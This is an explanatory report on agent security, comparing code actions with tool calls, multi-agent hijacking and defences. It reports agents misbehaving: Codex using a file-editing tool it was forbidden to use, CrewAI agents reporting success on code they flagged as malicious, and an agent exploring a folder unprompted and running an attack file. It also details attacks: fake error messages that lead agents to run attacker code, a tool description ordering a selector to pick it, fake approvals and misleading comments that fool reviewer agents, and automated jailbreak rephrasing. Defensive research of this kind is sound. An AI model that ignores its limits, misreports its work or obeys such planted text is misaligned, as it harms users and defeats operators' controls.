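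Whether the model makes tool calls or writes a program affects security as well as cost. If somebody has hidden an instruction in the description of a hotel bill, a model making tool calls will read it. If the model instead writes a program that uses only the amounts, the instruction has no effect. But the model then has to commit to all its calls before it has read any results, so it can't notice something odd halfway through and stop.

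### Why developers prefer code

Code actions for general-purpose agents go back to CodeAct, which Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). They gave 17 models 82 tasks that usually needed several tools, and had each model write its actions as Python, JSON or plain text. Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with Python. The format mattered less when a task needed only one call. Python's main advantages were loops and the ability to pass one tool's output straight to the next.

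*Code Mode*, a post by Varda and Pai for the internet company Cloudflare, offers another explanation. Models are trained on code from millions of real projects, but most of the tool calls in their training data are contrived examples. Cloudflare's Code Mode therefore turns the tools of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server into functions in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript. The model gets a single tool, which runs a program that calls those functions.

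Code also saves tokens, the pieces of words that models read and vendors charge for. An agent normally reads a description of every tool before it starts work. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes a case where looking up only the necessary tools cut this reading from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. It adds that an agent copying a two-hour meeting transcript from one service to another may process an extra 50,000 tokens, because the text passes through the model twice. Carey's *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post with the same short title, reports that the company's entire programming interface, with over 2,500 operations, takes about 1,000 tokens this way instead of 1.17 million.

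Those are best cases, in which the alternative is to describe every tool in full at the start. When Anthropic measured complex research tasks, calling tools from code reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297, which is still a large reduction (37%). Code actions are also no longer used only by enthusiasts. Cloudflare (2026) turns Code Mode on by default in its MCP portals, which combine many tool servers behind one gateway.

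### What the 2026 comparisons found

Tests published in 2026 support the claim that code is cheaper more clearly than the claim that it is more accurate.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models on 309 questions from BFCL v4, a standard benchmark for tool calling. Eleven of the models scored at least as well when they wrote tool calls as code as when they wrote them as JSON, and the largest gain was 10.6 percentage points. But the average over all 14 was slightly lower for code, at 77.0% against 78.6%, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini lost 20 to 27 points each. These three wrote line breaks incorrectly in longer scripts, so the scripts were not valid Python. Without these models, code averages 82.3% and JSON 78.0%. The researchers attribute the difference to model generation, but that doesn't quite fit, because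 GPT-5.4-mini had the problem and GPT-5, released months earlier, did not.

The tools in this test were stand-ins that returned their own arguments, so the test measured whether models made the right requests, not how well they handled real results. In a smaller test of 52 chained tasks, code raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 80.8% to 96.2% but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.5% to 73.1%. The paper's claim that every Anthropic model held up in all the smaller tests contradicts its own figures. Code's advantage was clearest when a task needed many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 began leaving some out when it had to write 72 separate JSON calls, but made all 100 when it could use code.

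*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested three open models on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. Having the models write code instead of making ordinary tool calls cut token use by 70% to 90%. Success rose from 86% to 99% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 36% to 56% for Nemotron-3-Nano, with no clear change for Gemma-4-26B. Nemotron's gain depended on notes describing what each tool returns. Without them, its success with code fell to 16%, below its 36% with ordinary tool calls, while Qwen's barely changed. The tasks came from only 21 templates and the tools responded instantly, so the results may not carry over to real services.

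*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three setups for coding agents: the usual set of tools, a shell without the file-editing tools, and a single tool that runs code. The researchers tested Claude Code and Codex on 93 computing tasks and 100 software repairs. Compared with the cheaper of the other two setups, the single tool cut Claude Code's costs by 24.6% on the computing tasks and Codex's by 19.9% on the repairs. The other two cost differences, including a 14.4% increase for Claude Code on the repairs, could have been due to chance. Success rates barely changed. The researchers couldn't switch off Codex's file-editing tool, so they forbade it in the prompt. Codex still used it 4 times in the runs they audited, compared with 344 times when it was allowed.

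The coding-agent comparison doesn't show whether structured tool calls are safer, because the agents with the usual tools already had a shell. If an agent can already run any command, replacing its editing tool with an interpreter gives an attacker almost no new capabilities.

### A refund tool with a limit

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can issue refunds. A developer writes a refund tool that pays at most $50 and accepts one refund per order, and the tool's own code checks both rules. An attacker then takes complete control of the model. If N is the number of orders the tool can refund, the most the shop can lose in refunds is

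loss ≤ $50 × N

With 300 orders, that is $15,000. The developer can reduce N by limiting the tool to the signed-in customer's orders. This limit holds however persuasive the attacker's text is, because the tool applies it regardless of what the model decides.

Now suppose the developer instead gives the agent a general Python interpreter and stores the shop's payment key where Python can read it. The prompt still tells the model to refund no more than $50. But a program can ask the payment company directly to refund any amount on any order that the key allows. The payment company may have its own limits, but it doesn't enforce the shop's $50 limit. The program can also send the key to the attacker, who can keep using it after the task ends.

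In a third design, the interpreter has no key and no network access. Its programs can call a refund function that runs in a separate process, which holds the key and checks the two rules. The shop can again lose at most $50 × N, even though the attacker can write programs.

Code does let the attacker reach that maximum faster. A loop can refund all 300 orders in seconds, while a model that makes one call at a time may take long enough for somebody to notice. Programs can also make many calls at once. If two requests for the same order arrive together, a badly written function might check both before recording either, and pay twice. The developer can prevent this by checking and recording each refund in a single step, and can add a daily limit to slow the attacker.

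### When tool calls are no safer

Putting an argument in JSON doesn't limit what the argument can do. A tool that accepts a shell command as a string lets the agent run code, and so does Cloudflare's "execute" tool, which is formally a structured call with one text argument. A narrower argument can still lead to code execution, as Antigravity's search pattern did.

Tools that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Lee and colleagues cite an attack on the code editor Cursor in which a public bug report could make the agent steal the user's private login keys. The agent had tools that could read local files and tools that could send data to the web, and it used them without asking the user. An agent that can edit files and run a project's tests can also run almost any program by writing it into a test.

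The refund limit can fail this way too. Suppose the support agent also has a tool that creates free replacement orders. An attacker can create an order, refund $50 on it, and repeat. Every call follows the rules, but N no longer has a limit. Checking each call separately wouldn't catch this unless the refund tool also checked that the customer had paid for the order. A cap on total refunds per day would at least limit the loss.

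To judge an agent's safety, the operator has to consider what its approved tools can do in combination as well as individually, which gets harder as the number of tools grows. An agent with ten tools has 90 ordered pairs of different tools, and one with 200 has 39,800.

### Keeping control inside a program

A restricted interpreter can keep a permission check on every call. In Varda and Pai's design, each program runs in an isolate, a lightweight JavaScript sandbox, without internet access. The program reaches the connected tool servers through objects called bindings. When it calls a function on a binding, the request goes to the agent's supervising program, which holds the access keys and adds the right one.

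Varda and Pai conclude that the generated code cannot leak any keys, which follows as long as the sandbox is secure and no tool returns a key. But the code can still leak data that the tools return. For example, a program with one binding for customer records and another for email could email the records to an attacker.

In Anthropic's version, programs can call a tool only if the developer has allowed it. Each call pauses the program and goes to the developer's software as a normal tool request, labelled as coming from code. The software can log the request, refuse it or ask a person. Anthropic suggests allowing tools that are safe to repeat, because a program may retry a failed call. The shop's refund tool meets that condition only because it rejects a second refund for the same order.

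A program also lets a reviewer see the whole plan before any of it runs. A reviewer approving 300 refunds one at a time may stop reading after the first few, but can see a loop over every order in the shop in a single line of code. Software can also list the functions a restricted program will call, though it usually can't determine what values they will receive, because these may depend on data the program hasn't fetched yet.

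Rai tested whether letting an agent write code makes prompt injection more likely to succeed. With the Qwen model and hostile text in tool results, attacks succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs with ordinary tool calls and 9.3% of 108 runs with code. The difference of six runs could easily be chance, and the test covered only six tasks. In a third version, a smaller model first picked two or three tools for each task, and no attack succeeded. Rai says this was mostly because the tools the attacker needed were unavailable.

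Using a model to choose which tools the agent sees gives attackers a new target, though. Rai added a malicious tool whose description included an instruction to select it for every task. A general-purpose model used as the selector included it in all 39 tasks. Showing the agent fewer tools may reduce the damage from an injection, but the operator still needs a permission check that doesn't depend on any model's choice.

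### What Code Mode changes

*DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) describes what an operator gains and loses with Code Mode. DADL is a file format for describing web services that lets a company run one shared program for all its services instead of a separate tool server for each. In Code Mode, the agent searches these descriptions and writes JavaScript that calls the operations it finds. Listing all 1,833 operations in DADL's public collection would take about 142,000 tokens, while Code Mode takes about 1,000. For a typical single service, the reduction is smaller, at 5.9-fold.

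A DADL file can label each operation as read, write, admin or dangerous. When generated code calls an operation, the shared program compares the label with the user's role before sending the request. It checks each call separately, so if a routine labelled "read" calls a dangerous operation, the program uses the "dangerous" label for that call.

Code Mode mainly reduces control outside the shared program, in the user's application. With ordinary MCP, the application receives each call with the tool's name and typed arguments, so it can ask for approval before a refund and allow a search without asking. Under Code Mode, it receives only requests to search or to execute code. A user who clicks "always allow" for code execution has in effect approved every operation, unless the shared program asks again. Dunkel concludes that approval prompts and logs have to work with the individual calls inside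 the code, and that rules have to be based on access levels instead of tool names.

Code Mode also changes prompt injection. With ordinary tool calls, an attacker tries to make the model request a particular tool. With Code Mode, the attacker can try to make it write a program that combines many operations in an unexpected order. Each call still goes through the same permission check, but the attacker has more combinations to use and doesn't have to persuade the model again at every step.

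DADL's checks depend on accurate labels. If someone labels a refund operation as "read", everyone with permission to read can issue refunds. DADL doesn't derive labels from the type of web request, because some requests that look like reads also change data. Dunkel's sandbox blocks network access and functions like eval, and limits how long a program runs and how many calls it makes. But Dunkel doesn't claim to have proven the sandbox secure, and reports no attacks to test it. An escape could be serious, since the shared program looks up the credentials for every connected service.

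Generated programs can also have bugs that tool calls don't. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes string manipulation among the new ways to attack them. If a model copies a customer's name into its program's source code, the name could run as code, as in shell injection. The same mistake in a JSON tool call might change an argument or cause an error, but it wouldn't add new instructions. A safer program fetches the name from a tool at runtime and keeps it in a variable, so the name never becomes source code.

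Carey describes another place to enforce permissions. Cloudflare's server lets generated code send a request to any of its roughly 2,500 operations, but the access token allows only the kinds of action the user approved when connecting. The server applies these limits whatever the code contains, though they may still be too broad for a particular task. For example, an agent given permission to change a website's firewall rules so that it can strengthen them could probably also weaken them.

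### Tracking data through a program

Permission checks on individual calls can't detect a harmful combination of permitted calls. CaMeL, the system that stopped every forged message in Choi and colleagues' tests, is meant to solve this by tracking where the data in each call came from.

According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call against the origin of its data and the context. Suppose a message to a shop's support agent asks for a customer's order details and gives an email address to send them to. The agent has permission to read orders and to send email, so checking each call on its own would allow both. A sandbox wouldn't help, because it has to let the agent send email. With CaMeL, the operator could allow order details to go only to an address from the shop's records. CaMeL would then block the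 email, because the address came from the message.

Tracking where a value came from is easier in a program than in a series of ordinary tool calls. A program specifies which result goes to which function, so the interpreter can follow a value from one call to the next. When a model reads a result and then writes a new tool call, the surrounding software can't easily determine whether an address in that call came from the user, a database or a stranger's email.

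Python is poorly suited to strong guarantees, however. *Operationalizing CaMeL* names three features that make programs hard to analyse: values can change type, errors can change which code runs next, and reflection lets code inspect and alter itself. Errors can also leak information. If a program stops with an error only when a hidden number is above 1,000, anyone who sees the error learns that the number is above 1,000, even though the program never copied it anywhere.

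The paper proposes a smaller language with simple conditions and loops with a fixed maximum length. These maximums would make data easier to follow and let the shop calculate the worst case before running a program. For example, a program that can call the refund function at most ten times can refund at most $500. But in Choi and colleagues' tests, strict tracking already kept the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks, and a smaller language would take away more of the freedom that makes code attractive.

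### Which design to choose

An operator comparing two designs should look at the functions an attacker could reach, the credentials the running code holds, and the place where permission is enforced. For the shop, the possibilities look like this:

| Design | What an attacker can reach | Where the payment key is | What enforces the $50 limit | Most the shop can lose in refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
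| JSON call to the refund tool | The refund tool | With the tool | The tool | $50 × N |
| JSON call to a shell tool | Any program | On the agent's machine | Only the prompt | Whatever the key allows |
| General interpreter | Any program | On the agent's machine | Only the prompt | Whatever the key allows |
| Restricted interpreter with a refund function | The refund function | In a separate process | The function | $50 × N |
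| Restricted interpreter with a function for any payment request | Every payment operation the key allows | In a separate process | Only the prompt | Whatever the key allows |

The last design prevents an attacker from stealing the key but still lets them use it for as long as the program runs. The operator also needs narrow functions to prevent this misuse.

Ordinary tool calls are the better choice for an agent with a few fixed jobs, such as looking up orders and refunding them. Such an agent would gain little from writing loops, and the operator has no sandbox to maintain. Anthropic acknowledges that running generated code adds security concerns and operational work that direct tool calls avoid. Code is worth that effort when an agent has hundreds of tools or has to process thousands of records.

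Unlike narrow tool calls, a restricted interpreter also depends on its sandbox to enforce its limits. If an attacker's program escapes into the process that holds the payment key, the shop's maximum loss rises from $50 × N to whatever the key allows.

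## What happens when one agent runs another agent's code?

Many systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own prompt and tools. A planner receives the user's request and delegates parts of it. One agent reads files and web pages, another writes programs, and a third, the executor, runs them. A stranger's instruction can still spread through the messages the agents send each other, even though the agent that reads strangers' text can't run anything and the executor never opens a stranger's page. The division may therefore offer less protection over a single agent than it appears to.

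### How a stranger's text becomes an internal request

Suppose a user asks what a report on a website says. The page shows a false error message saying the report opens only after someone runs an attached file.

| Message | Content | Apparent sender |
|---|---|---|
| Website to reader | False error: run the attached file to see the report | An outside website |
| Reader to planner | The report opens only after someone runs the file | The reader |
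| Planner to executor | Run the file and return the report | The planner |

Each agent does its job. The reader reports what it found, and the planner looks for a way around the problem. But the planner's message to the executor doesn't show that the idea came from a website, so an executor told to distrust websites and obey the planner will run the file. If the system has a coding agent, the planner may ask it to write a program that opens the file, and the executor then receives the attacker's idea as code from another agent.

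The user's restrictions can disappear in the same way. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user lets a planner summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email asks for a payment. The planner passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that it only had permission to read, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

Summaries also drop warning signs. Wang and Mannby (2026) measured this on Claude Code in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. They planted forged records in a folder and asked questions about its contents. The forgeries lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. When the model Opus 5 read the folder itself, it pointed out the missing line in all 180 runs and gave the attacker's answer once. When it had to send Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, to read the folder, Haiku's summary mentioned the problem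 in only 96 of 180 runs, and Opus 5 gave the attacker's answer in 75. When a second Opus 5 did the reading, the first never gave the attacker's answer. Most of the harm therefore came from the weaker reader, with little from delegation alone.

These runs measured wrong answers, not code execution. The attack also did not work in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with one search. Using a strong model to read the files does not guarantee that it will catch forgeries, because the main model in Codex accepted another type of forgery in 172 of 180 runs when it read the files itself.

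### The March 2025 experiment

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested the false-error attack on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. The researchers kept the default settings as far as they could. In AutoGen they tried three ways of deciding which agent acts next: a planner that chooses, a planner that also keeps a list of tasks, and a fixed rotation. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024. The Gemini models didn't work with CrewAI.

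The user's request was harmless, such as showing the contents of a file. The attack text imitated a Python error, a blocked WordPress page or a plain "access denied" notice, with a claim that the agents had to run a file to read it. In the main version, a web page led the agents to download that file. It held a short program that would have given the attacker a command line on the user's machine. The researchers didn't disguise the program, so a careful model could have recognised it. They altered the executor to record the attempt instead of running the program. Each pairing of model and framework setting had 60 runs, made up of three error messages, two wordings of the request and ten repeats of each combination.

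The researchers also ran three controls. In the first, they asked the systems to read a harmless file or page, and the systems succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. In the second, they asked the systems directly to run malicious code, and in the third, they used three prompt injections from earlier research.

| System | Malicious web page | Earlier injections | Direct request |
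|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, planner with task list | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, planner | 64% | No figure | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed rotation | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

These averages give the paper's headline range of 45% to 64% for a malicious web page. The AutoGen figures are probably too low. The paper's results for each model average 67%, 70% and 77% for web pages and 58%, 64% and 58% for local files, so the two columns seem to be swapped.

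The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini ran the attacker's program every time in AutoGen's fixed rotation, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 2% of runs in MetaGPT. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but when the request came from a web page, it did so in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the system.

Simpler pages worked less often. When one page held both the false error and the program, AutoGen ran the program 19% to 22% of the time. A screenshot of the attack text succeeded 27% to 36% of the time. In CrewAI, the researchers also tried to steal personal data that the agents could look up, which would do harm even if the agents ran in a well-isolated container. With GPT-4o in every role, this attack succeeded through a web page in 27% of runs.

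A refusal by one agent didn't always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the executor ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent noted in its code that the program was malicious but reported success to the planner, which ordered it to run the program. Another system finished its task with a harmless file, then explored the folder unprompted and ran an attack file it found there.

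### Control-flow hijacking and prompt injection

Triedman and colleagues call their attack control-flow hijacking. Control flow is the order in which a system's agents act. In a team of agents, it depends on metadata such as status reports and error messages, as well as on the data the user asked for. If d is a harmless document and d′ the attacker's version, the attack changes the sequence like this:

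- Normal: plan → read(d) → report
- Hijacked: plan → read(d′) → run(d′)

They argue that ordinary indirect prompt injection attacks one agent's reasoning, while hijacking plants false metadata to attack the coordination between agents. Their evidence for this difference is that the earlier injections almost never succeeded.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The false error is itself an indirect prompt injection in the usual sense. One version included instructions on which agent to contact and what command to give it. The control shows only that text written for these systems works better than three stock templates.

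The distinction is still useful for defence. A filter that checks whether an agent has abandoned its task may detect nothing, because every agent is still trying to show the user the file. Someone has to follow the whole sequence to see that a request to read a file ended with an agent running it.

### Do models obey other agents more readily?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025) gave 18 models the same malicious command in three ways. Seventeen ran it when it came straight from a user, and 15 ran it when it was hidden in a document. All 18 ran it when one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent that had a terminal. These included Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models that had resisted at least one of the other attacks.

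The 100% figure is the share of models counted as vulnerable, not the share of attempts that succeeded. A model counted as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded. However, one of the six prompts worked on every model in the two-agent setup.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. Their results may have a simpler explanation. The original prompts contained suspicious language, such as orders to ignore everything the model knew, but the first agent passed on only the bare command. The second agent, whose whole job was to carry out the first one's instructions, may have obeyed because those warning signs were missing, as they were from Haiku's summaries.

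In simulations, Wang and Mannby found that models adopted a forged report in 85% of trials when it arrived as a sub-agent's result and in 46% when the same words came from a peer. In their tests of Claude Code and Codex, though, explicit instructions aimed at automated readers failed in every test. The forged records that succeeded contained no such instructions. Neither study repeats the March 2025 experiment on current models, so that experiment's success rates describe systems from 2024 and early 2025.

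### Does a reviewer help?

A reviewer agent can reduce the risk considerably, but how well it works depends on the model and on what the attacker writes. In *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) gave teams of agents 164 small Python problems. To simulate an attacker who could alter the code after the coding agent had written it, they inserted a function that sends a password file to an outside address. They counted an attack as successful if the function was still in the finished code. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini when the attacker could tamper with every new version.

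| Team | Attacks that succeeded | Model calls, no attack | Model calls, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100% | 164 | 164 |
| Coder and tester | 100% | 347 | 350 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 6.7% | 529 | 1,153 |

The tester didn't help because the extra function didn't affect the answers. The reviewer caught most of the attacks, although its prompt covered only correctness. Using the reviewer raised the number of model calls by about half in normal use and more than tripled it under attack, because each rejection started another round. The share of problems solved barely changed. But with two smaller models, Code Llama and Mistral 7B, about 95% of attacks got past the reviewer.

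The researchers also tried a security agent that checked only the coder-and-tester team's final code. This required one extra call per problem and stopped the plain attack every time with GPT-4.1-mini. But two comments falsely claiming that the harmful lines were inactive let 43% of attacks through, and a comment with wrongly labelled examples of safe and harmful functions let 72% through. An operator could strip comments before review, since Python ignores them, but an attacker can also put misleading text in variable names.

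False approvals have a similar effect. In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, Sidot (2026) built a five-agent pipeline that turned public issues into deployed code. One issue contained a request for a usage-tracking feature that would send the program's secret settings to an attacker, along with a false claim that the company's security team had approved it. The scanning agent passed about 80% of the resulting code, and reviewers cited the fake approval in their notes.

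The scanner still helped. The malicious code was deployed in 4 of 40 runs (10%) with the scanner, compared with 35% and 55% in the two groups of 20 runs without it. One reason is that the coding agent sometimes removed the secrets after a scanner warning. Sidot's company sells a firewall for language models, and the groups were small, but the results support keeping an imperfect reviewer.

The timing of a review also matters. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) put malicious instructions into the prompts of chosen agents in three software-writing systems. Corrupting agents that wrote or tested code did much more damage than corrupting agents that only designed the program. In one system, ChatDev, the most effective attack on a single stage was corrupting the testers. A review before testing can therefore miss later changes, and a review after testing is too late to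 stop code that ran during the tests. The reviewer should approve one exact version before anything runs it, and the executor should compare hashes and refuse to run any other version.

An agent that reviews another agent's work doesn't need tools that can change anything. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case where one agent read a web page and followed a hidden instruction to delete a file. A second agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, fetched the same page and made the same deletion.

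### Is the framework the vulnerable part?

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant in two frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. Each version had a planner, a news agent and a stock agent that could run Python, and the same attacks applied to both. In one attack, a user got the stock agent's code to read credentials from a host folder that somebody had mistakenly shared with its container. In another, the code fetched an access token from the cloud provider's internal service. Unit 42 says that neither framework is inherently vulnerable, and that the usual causes are insecure design, bad configuration and unsafe tools.

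The study supports this for its own attacks, since replacing CrewAI with AutoGen wouldn't remove a password from a shared folder. But Unit 42 deliberately made the two applications identical, so comparing them shows little about what each framework does by default. Triedman and colleagues mostly used the defaults and found a large difference between frameworks. With GPT-4o, a malicious local file succeeded in 87% to 97% of AutoGen runs and 8% of MetaGPT runs. MetaGPT was no safer in general, since a malicious web page succeeded in 90% of its runs with the same model. Developers can build a safe or an unsafe system in either framework, but many will keep the default team of agents, so the framework's creators share responsibility for what that team can do.

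### Typed messages

The false error worked because the page's contents and the system's error reports travelled in the same free text. A developer can separate them by giving each message fixed fields. The program that fetches the page, not the model, sets a status field to one of a few values, such as "found" or "access denied". Ordinary code then selects the next step based on that field. A page that loads successfully has the status "found", even if its text describes an error.

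Lupinacci and colleagues found that a tool with a narrow input field can stop an attack from spreading between agents. They replaced the second agent's terminal with a tool that only checks whether a network address responds. The first agent still passed on an address with a malicious command attached, but the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. The attack failed on all three models they tested. It succeeded on all three when the tool instead ran a file-search program that can start other programs, as Antigravity's tool did.

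As with tool calls, a typed format adds no safety to a field meant to carry code. The planner may also treat a false error in the contents field as real, so typed messages work best when the planner cannot turn a reading task into an instruction to run something.

### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where information came from. When one agent delegates to another, the label has to stay attached as agents summarise the information, store it or write code based on it. The surrounding software must manage the label, because a model could leave it out of a summary, just as Haiku left out the missing reference line.

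In *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), the software that connects to each data source attaches the labels, and agents can't remove them. An email keeps its label no matter how an agent describes it. The paper's labels mark how sensitive data is, but the same method can mark a web page as untrusted.

Deciding which outputs should inherit a label is hard. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a document can influence an agent's decision without any of its words appearing in the output. If a page leads the planner to choose a different program, comparing the page's text with the program's won't reveal the connection. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, looks for such influence, but only in records of finished runs, so it can't stop an attack in progress.

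The cautious alternative is to label everything a model writes with the sources of everything it has read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Starting a fresh agent for each subtask slows this, because the new agent has read less.

Coarse labels are still useful if the executor uses them to limit what code can access rather than to refuse to run it. Code from an agent that has read an outside page could run without network access or credentials, while code based only on the company's own files could have both. If a label is too cautious, the executor can still produce the chart or summary, with some inconvenience.

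### Why a verified sender isn't enough

Cryptographically signing the messages between agents would not stop the false-error attack. A valid signature shows that the planner sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. Both are true in this attack, because the planner did ask the executor to run the file, prompted by text on the website. As *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) notes, an authenticated message can still contain malicious instructions.

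Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested this difference with a team of agents that managed an email database. They replaced the agent that approves actions with a program that approved everything and held the signing key. Without further checks, all the unsafe actions went through. They still went through when a signature was required, because the corrupted approver could sign. When the executor looked up each action in a separate list of permitted actions, it blocked every unsafe one and allowed every legitimate one, even though the approver was still corrupted.

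The perfect score shows that the executor enforced the list. Because the researchers wrote both the list and the 60 tasks, it doesn't show that anyone could write an equally good list for a real company. Signatures still help against an outsider who doesn't have the key.

### An executor that checks authority

DelegateGuard uses a similar check and also limits what one agent can pass to another. Each agent holds a grant listing the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to and how many more times others may delegate the task. When a parent agent delegates to a child, the software requires:

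- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the child's list is also on the parent's. If the user cancels the task, the grants of all the agents below it stop working too.

In the false-error example, the user asked only to read a report. The planner's grant would let it read the report but not run code, so the planner couldn't give the executor permission to run the file, however convincing the error was. The finance agent couldn't make a payment on behalf of a planner with read-only permission either.

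Tran-Truong and colleagues tested two open models on 45 tasks with injected instructions. One model attempted the attacker's action in 42 tasks and the other in 44, and the software blocked every attempt. In a separate set of 90 longer runs, the software reduced the rate of data leaks from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks. It can't stop every leak, because an agent may hide data in a message to a destination that the task allows and the attacker can see.

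Similarly, if the user asks for a chart, the grant has to include running Python, and a check that only considers the type of operation will also allow the attacker's Python. Like a limit built into a tool, the check also doesn't restrict a program that has its own network connection.

### A separate sandbox for each agent

For tasks that need code, the operator can give each agent its own sandbox with only what its role requires. The reader needs web access but no interpreter. The executor needs an interpreter but usually no web access or passwords, and the planner needs neither an interpreter nor web access. If all of them share one container, a program that the executor runs can read the reader's login cookies or alter the planner's saved notes, even if each agent has its own prompt.

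The agents still have to exchange files, which can easily expose too much, as Unit 42's shared folder shows. A safer design copies in only the files a step needs and copies out only the expected result. It should also label the result as untrusted, because a chart or text file from the attacker's program could contain instructions for the next agent that reads it.

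## How often do agents run risky or harmful code?

In the false-error attack on teams of agents, the user was innocent and the harmful instruction came from a web page. Many published rates instead come from cases where the user asks for the harm directly. Other evidence comes from ordinary work with no attacker. People often quote these results together, although an agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

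If a resentful employee tells the spreadsheet agent to delete the invoice archive, that tests whether the agent obeys a harmful user. If the same instruction is in a cell of a supplier's spreadsheet, it tests whether the agent obeys injected content. If the employee only asks for a tidier folder and the agent deletes the archive by mistake, the agent has done damage during a harmless task.

Injection rates are the most relevant to remote code execution, because injection is how an outsider makes an agent run code. An employee who can already delete an archive by hand gains little from an agent that will delete it on request. Whether agents obey harmful users matters more when the agent has permissions the user lacks, or when the code would attack somebody else.

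### Refusing, failing and succeeding

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RedCode*, gave every test one of three outcomes, which later studies have kept:

- Refusal: the agent declines the request.
- Execution failure: the agent goes ahead, but the harm doesn't happen, for example because its code has a bug.
- Attack success: the harm happens.

The refusal rate, failure rate and attack success rate are the shares of test cases with each outcome, so they add up to 100%.

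An agent can have a low attack success rate because it refuses harmful requests or because it programs too badly to carry them out. Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, tested an agent called OpenCodeInterpreter with a small CodeLlama model. When they asked it directly to run harmful code, it refused 32% of the requests, tried and failed on 62%, and succeeded on only 6%. After they reworded the requests and retried, it succeeded 62% of the time.

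### RedCode

RedCode (2024) tested models that are now old, but later studies reuse its test cases. The part about running code has 4,050 test cases in 25 scenarios, such as deleting a system file, installing an unofficial copy of a package or handling random numbers carelessly in security code. RedCode has 30 Python programs for each scenario and translates those for 20 scenarios into shell commands, for a total of 1,350 programs. Each program appears as code, as a short English summary and as a step-by-step English description.

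Every test runs in a container with the files, websites and processes that the program needs, and a script then checks what happened. For example, if the request was to delete the system's list of user accounts, the script checks whether the file is still there. Earlier benchmarks often had a second model judge a transcript, which is less reliable because an agent can claim to have deleted a file that still exists.

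RedCode tested 19 agents, built from three agent programs and a range of models. The agents most often refused requests that touched the operating system or its files. They rarely refused code that was merely buggy, such as a program that doesn't handle an unexpected input. This is unsurprising, because running a buggy program usually does no harm until somebody relies on it. But RedCode's overall success rate counts running buggy code the same as deleting a system file, so the rate for a particular scenario is more informative than the total.

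How a request was written also affected whether agents refused it. An agent using GPT-4 was less likely to refuse a request in English than the same request as code, and less likely to refuse shell commands than Python. Guo and colleagues suggest that requests in English seem less risky because the agent has yet to write the dangerous code. Some agents refused more often when a sentence urging them to run the code was added. Instructions to be careful about safety helped a little, but the success rate of risky requests stayed high.

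RedCode also has 160 prompts that ask for malware. Refusal rates ranged from 0% for an agent using Mistral-7B to 96.9% for one using Claude Opus. These rates measure whether an agent will write malware, not whether it will run it on its user's machine, so they shouldn't be averaged with the other figures.

### What RedCodeAgent's 82 extra successes mean

Testing an agent with a fixed list of requests underestimates what a persistent attacker can do, because an attacker can reword a request after a refusal. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, describes an attacking agent that automates this persistence using GPT-4o-mini. It sends a request to the agent under test and gets the outcome from a scoring script. It can then rephrase the request, ask for different code with the same effect, or apply a published jailbreak, a technique for getting a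 model to comply with something it would normally refuse. It also records successful attacks and consults the three most similar ones before each new attack.

The researchers used 810 RedCode requests in English, 30 for each of 27 scenarios. The table shows attack success rates.

| Agent under test | Plain request | RedCodeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| ReAct | 56.7% | 75.9% |
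| Cursor | 62.6% | 72.7% |
| Codeium | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| MetaGPT | 25.0% | 45.6% |

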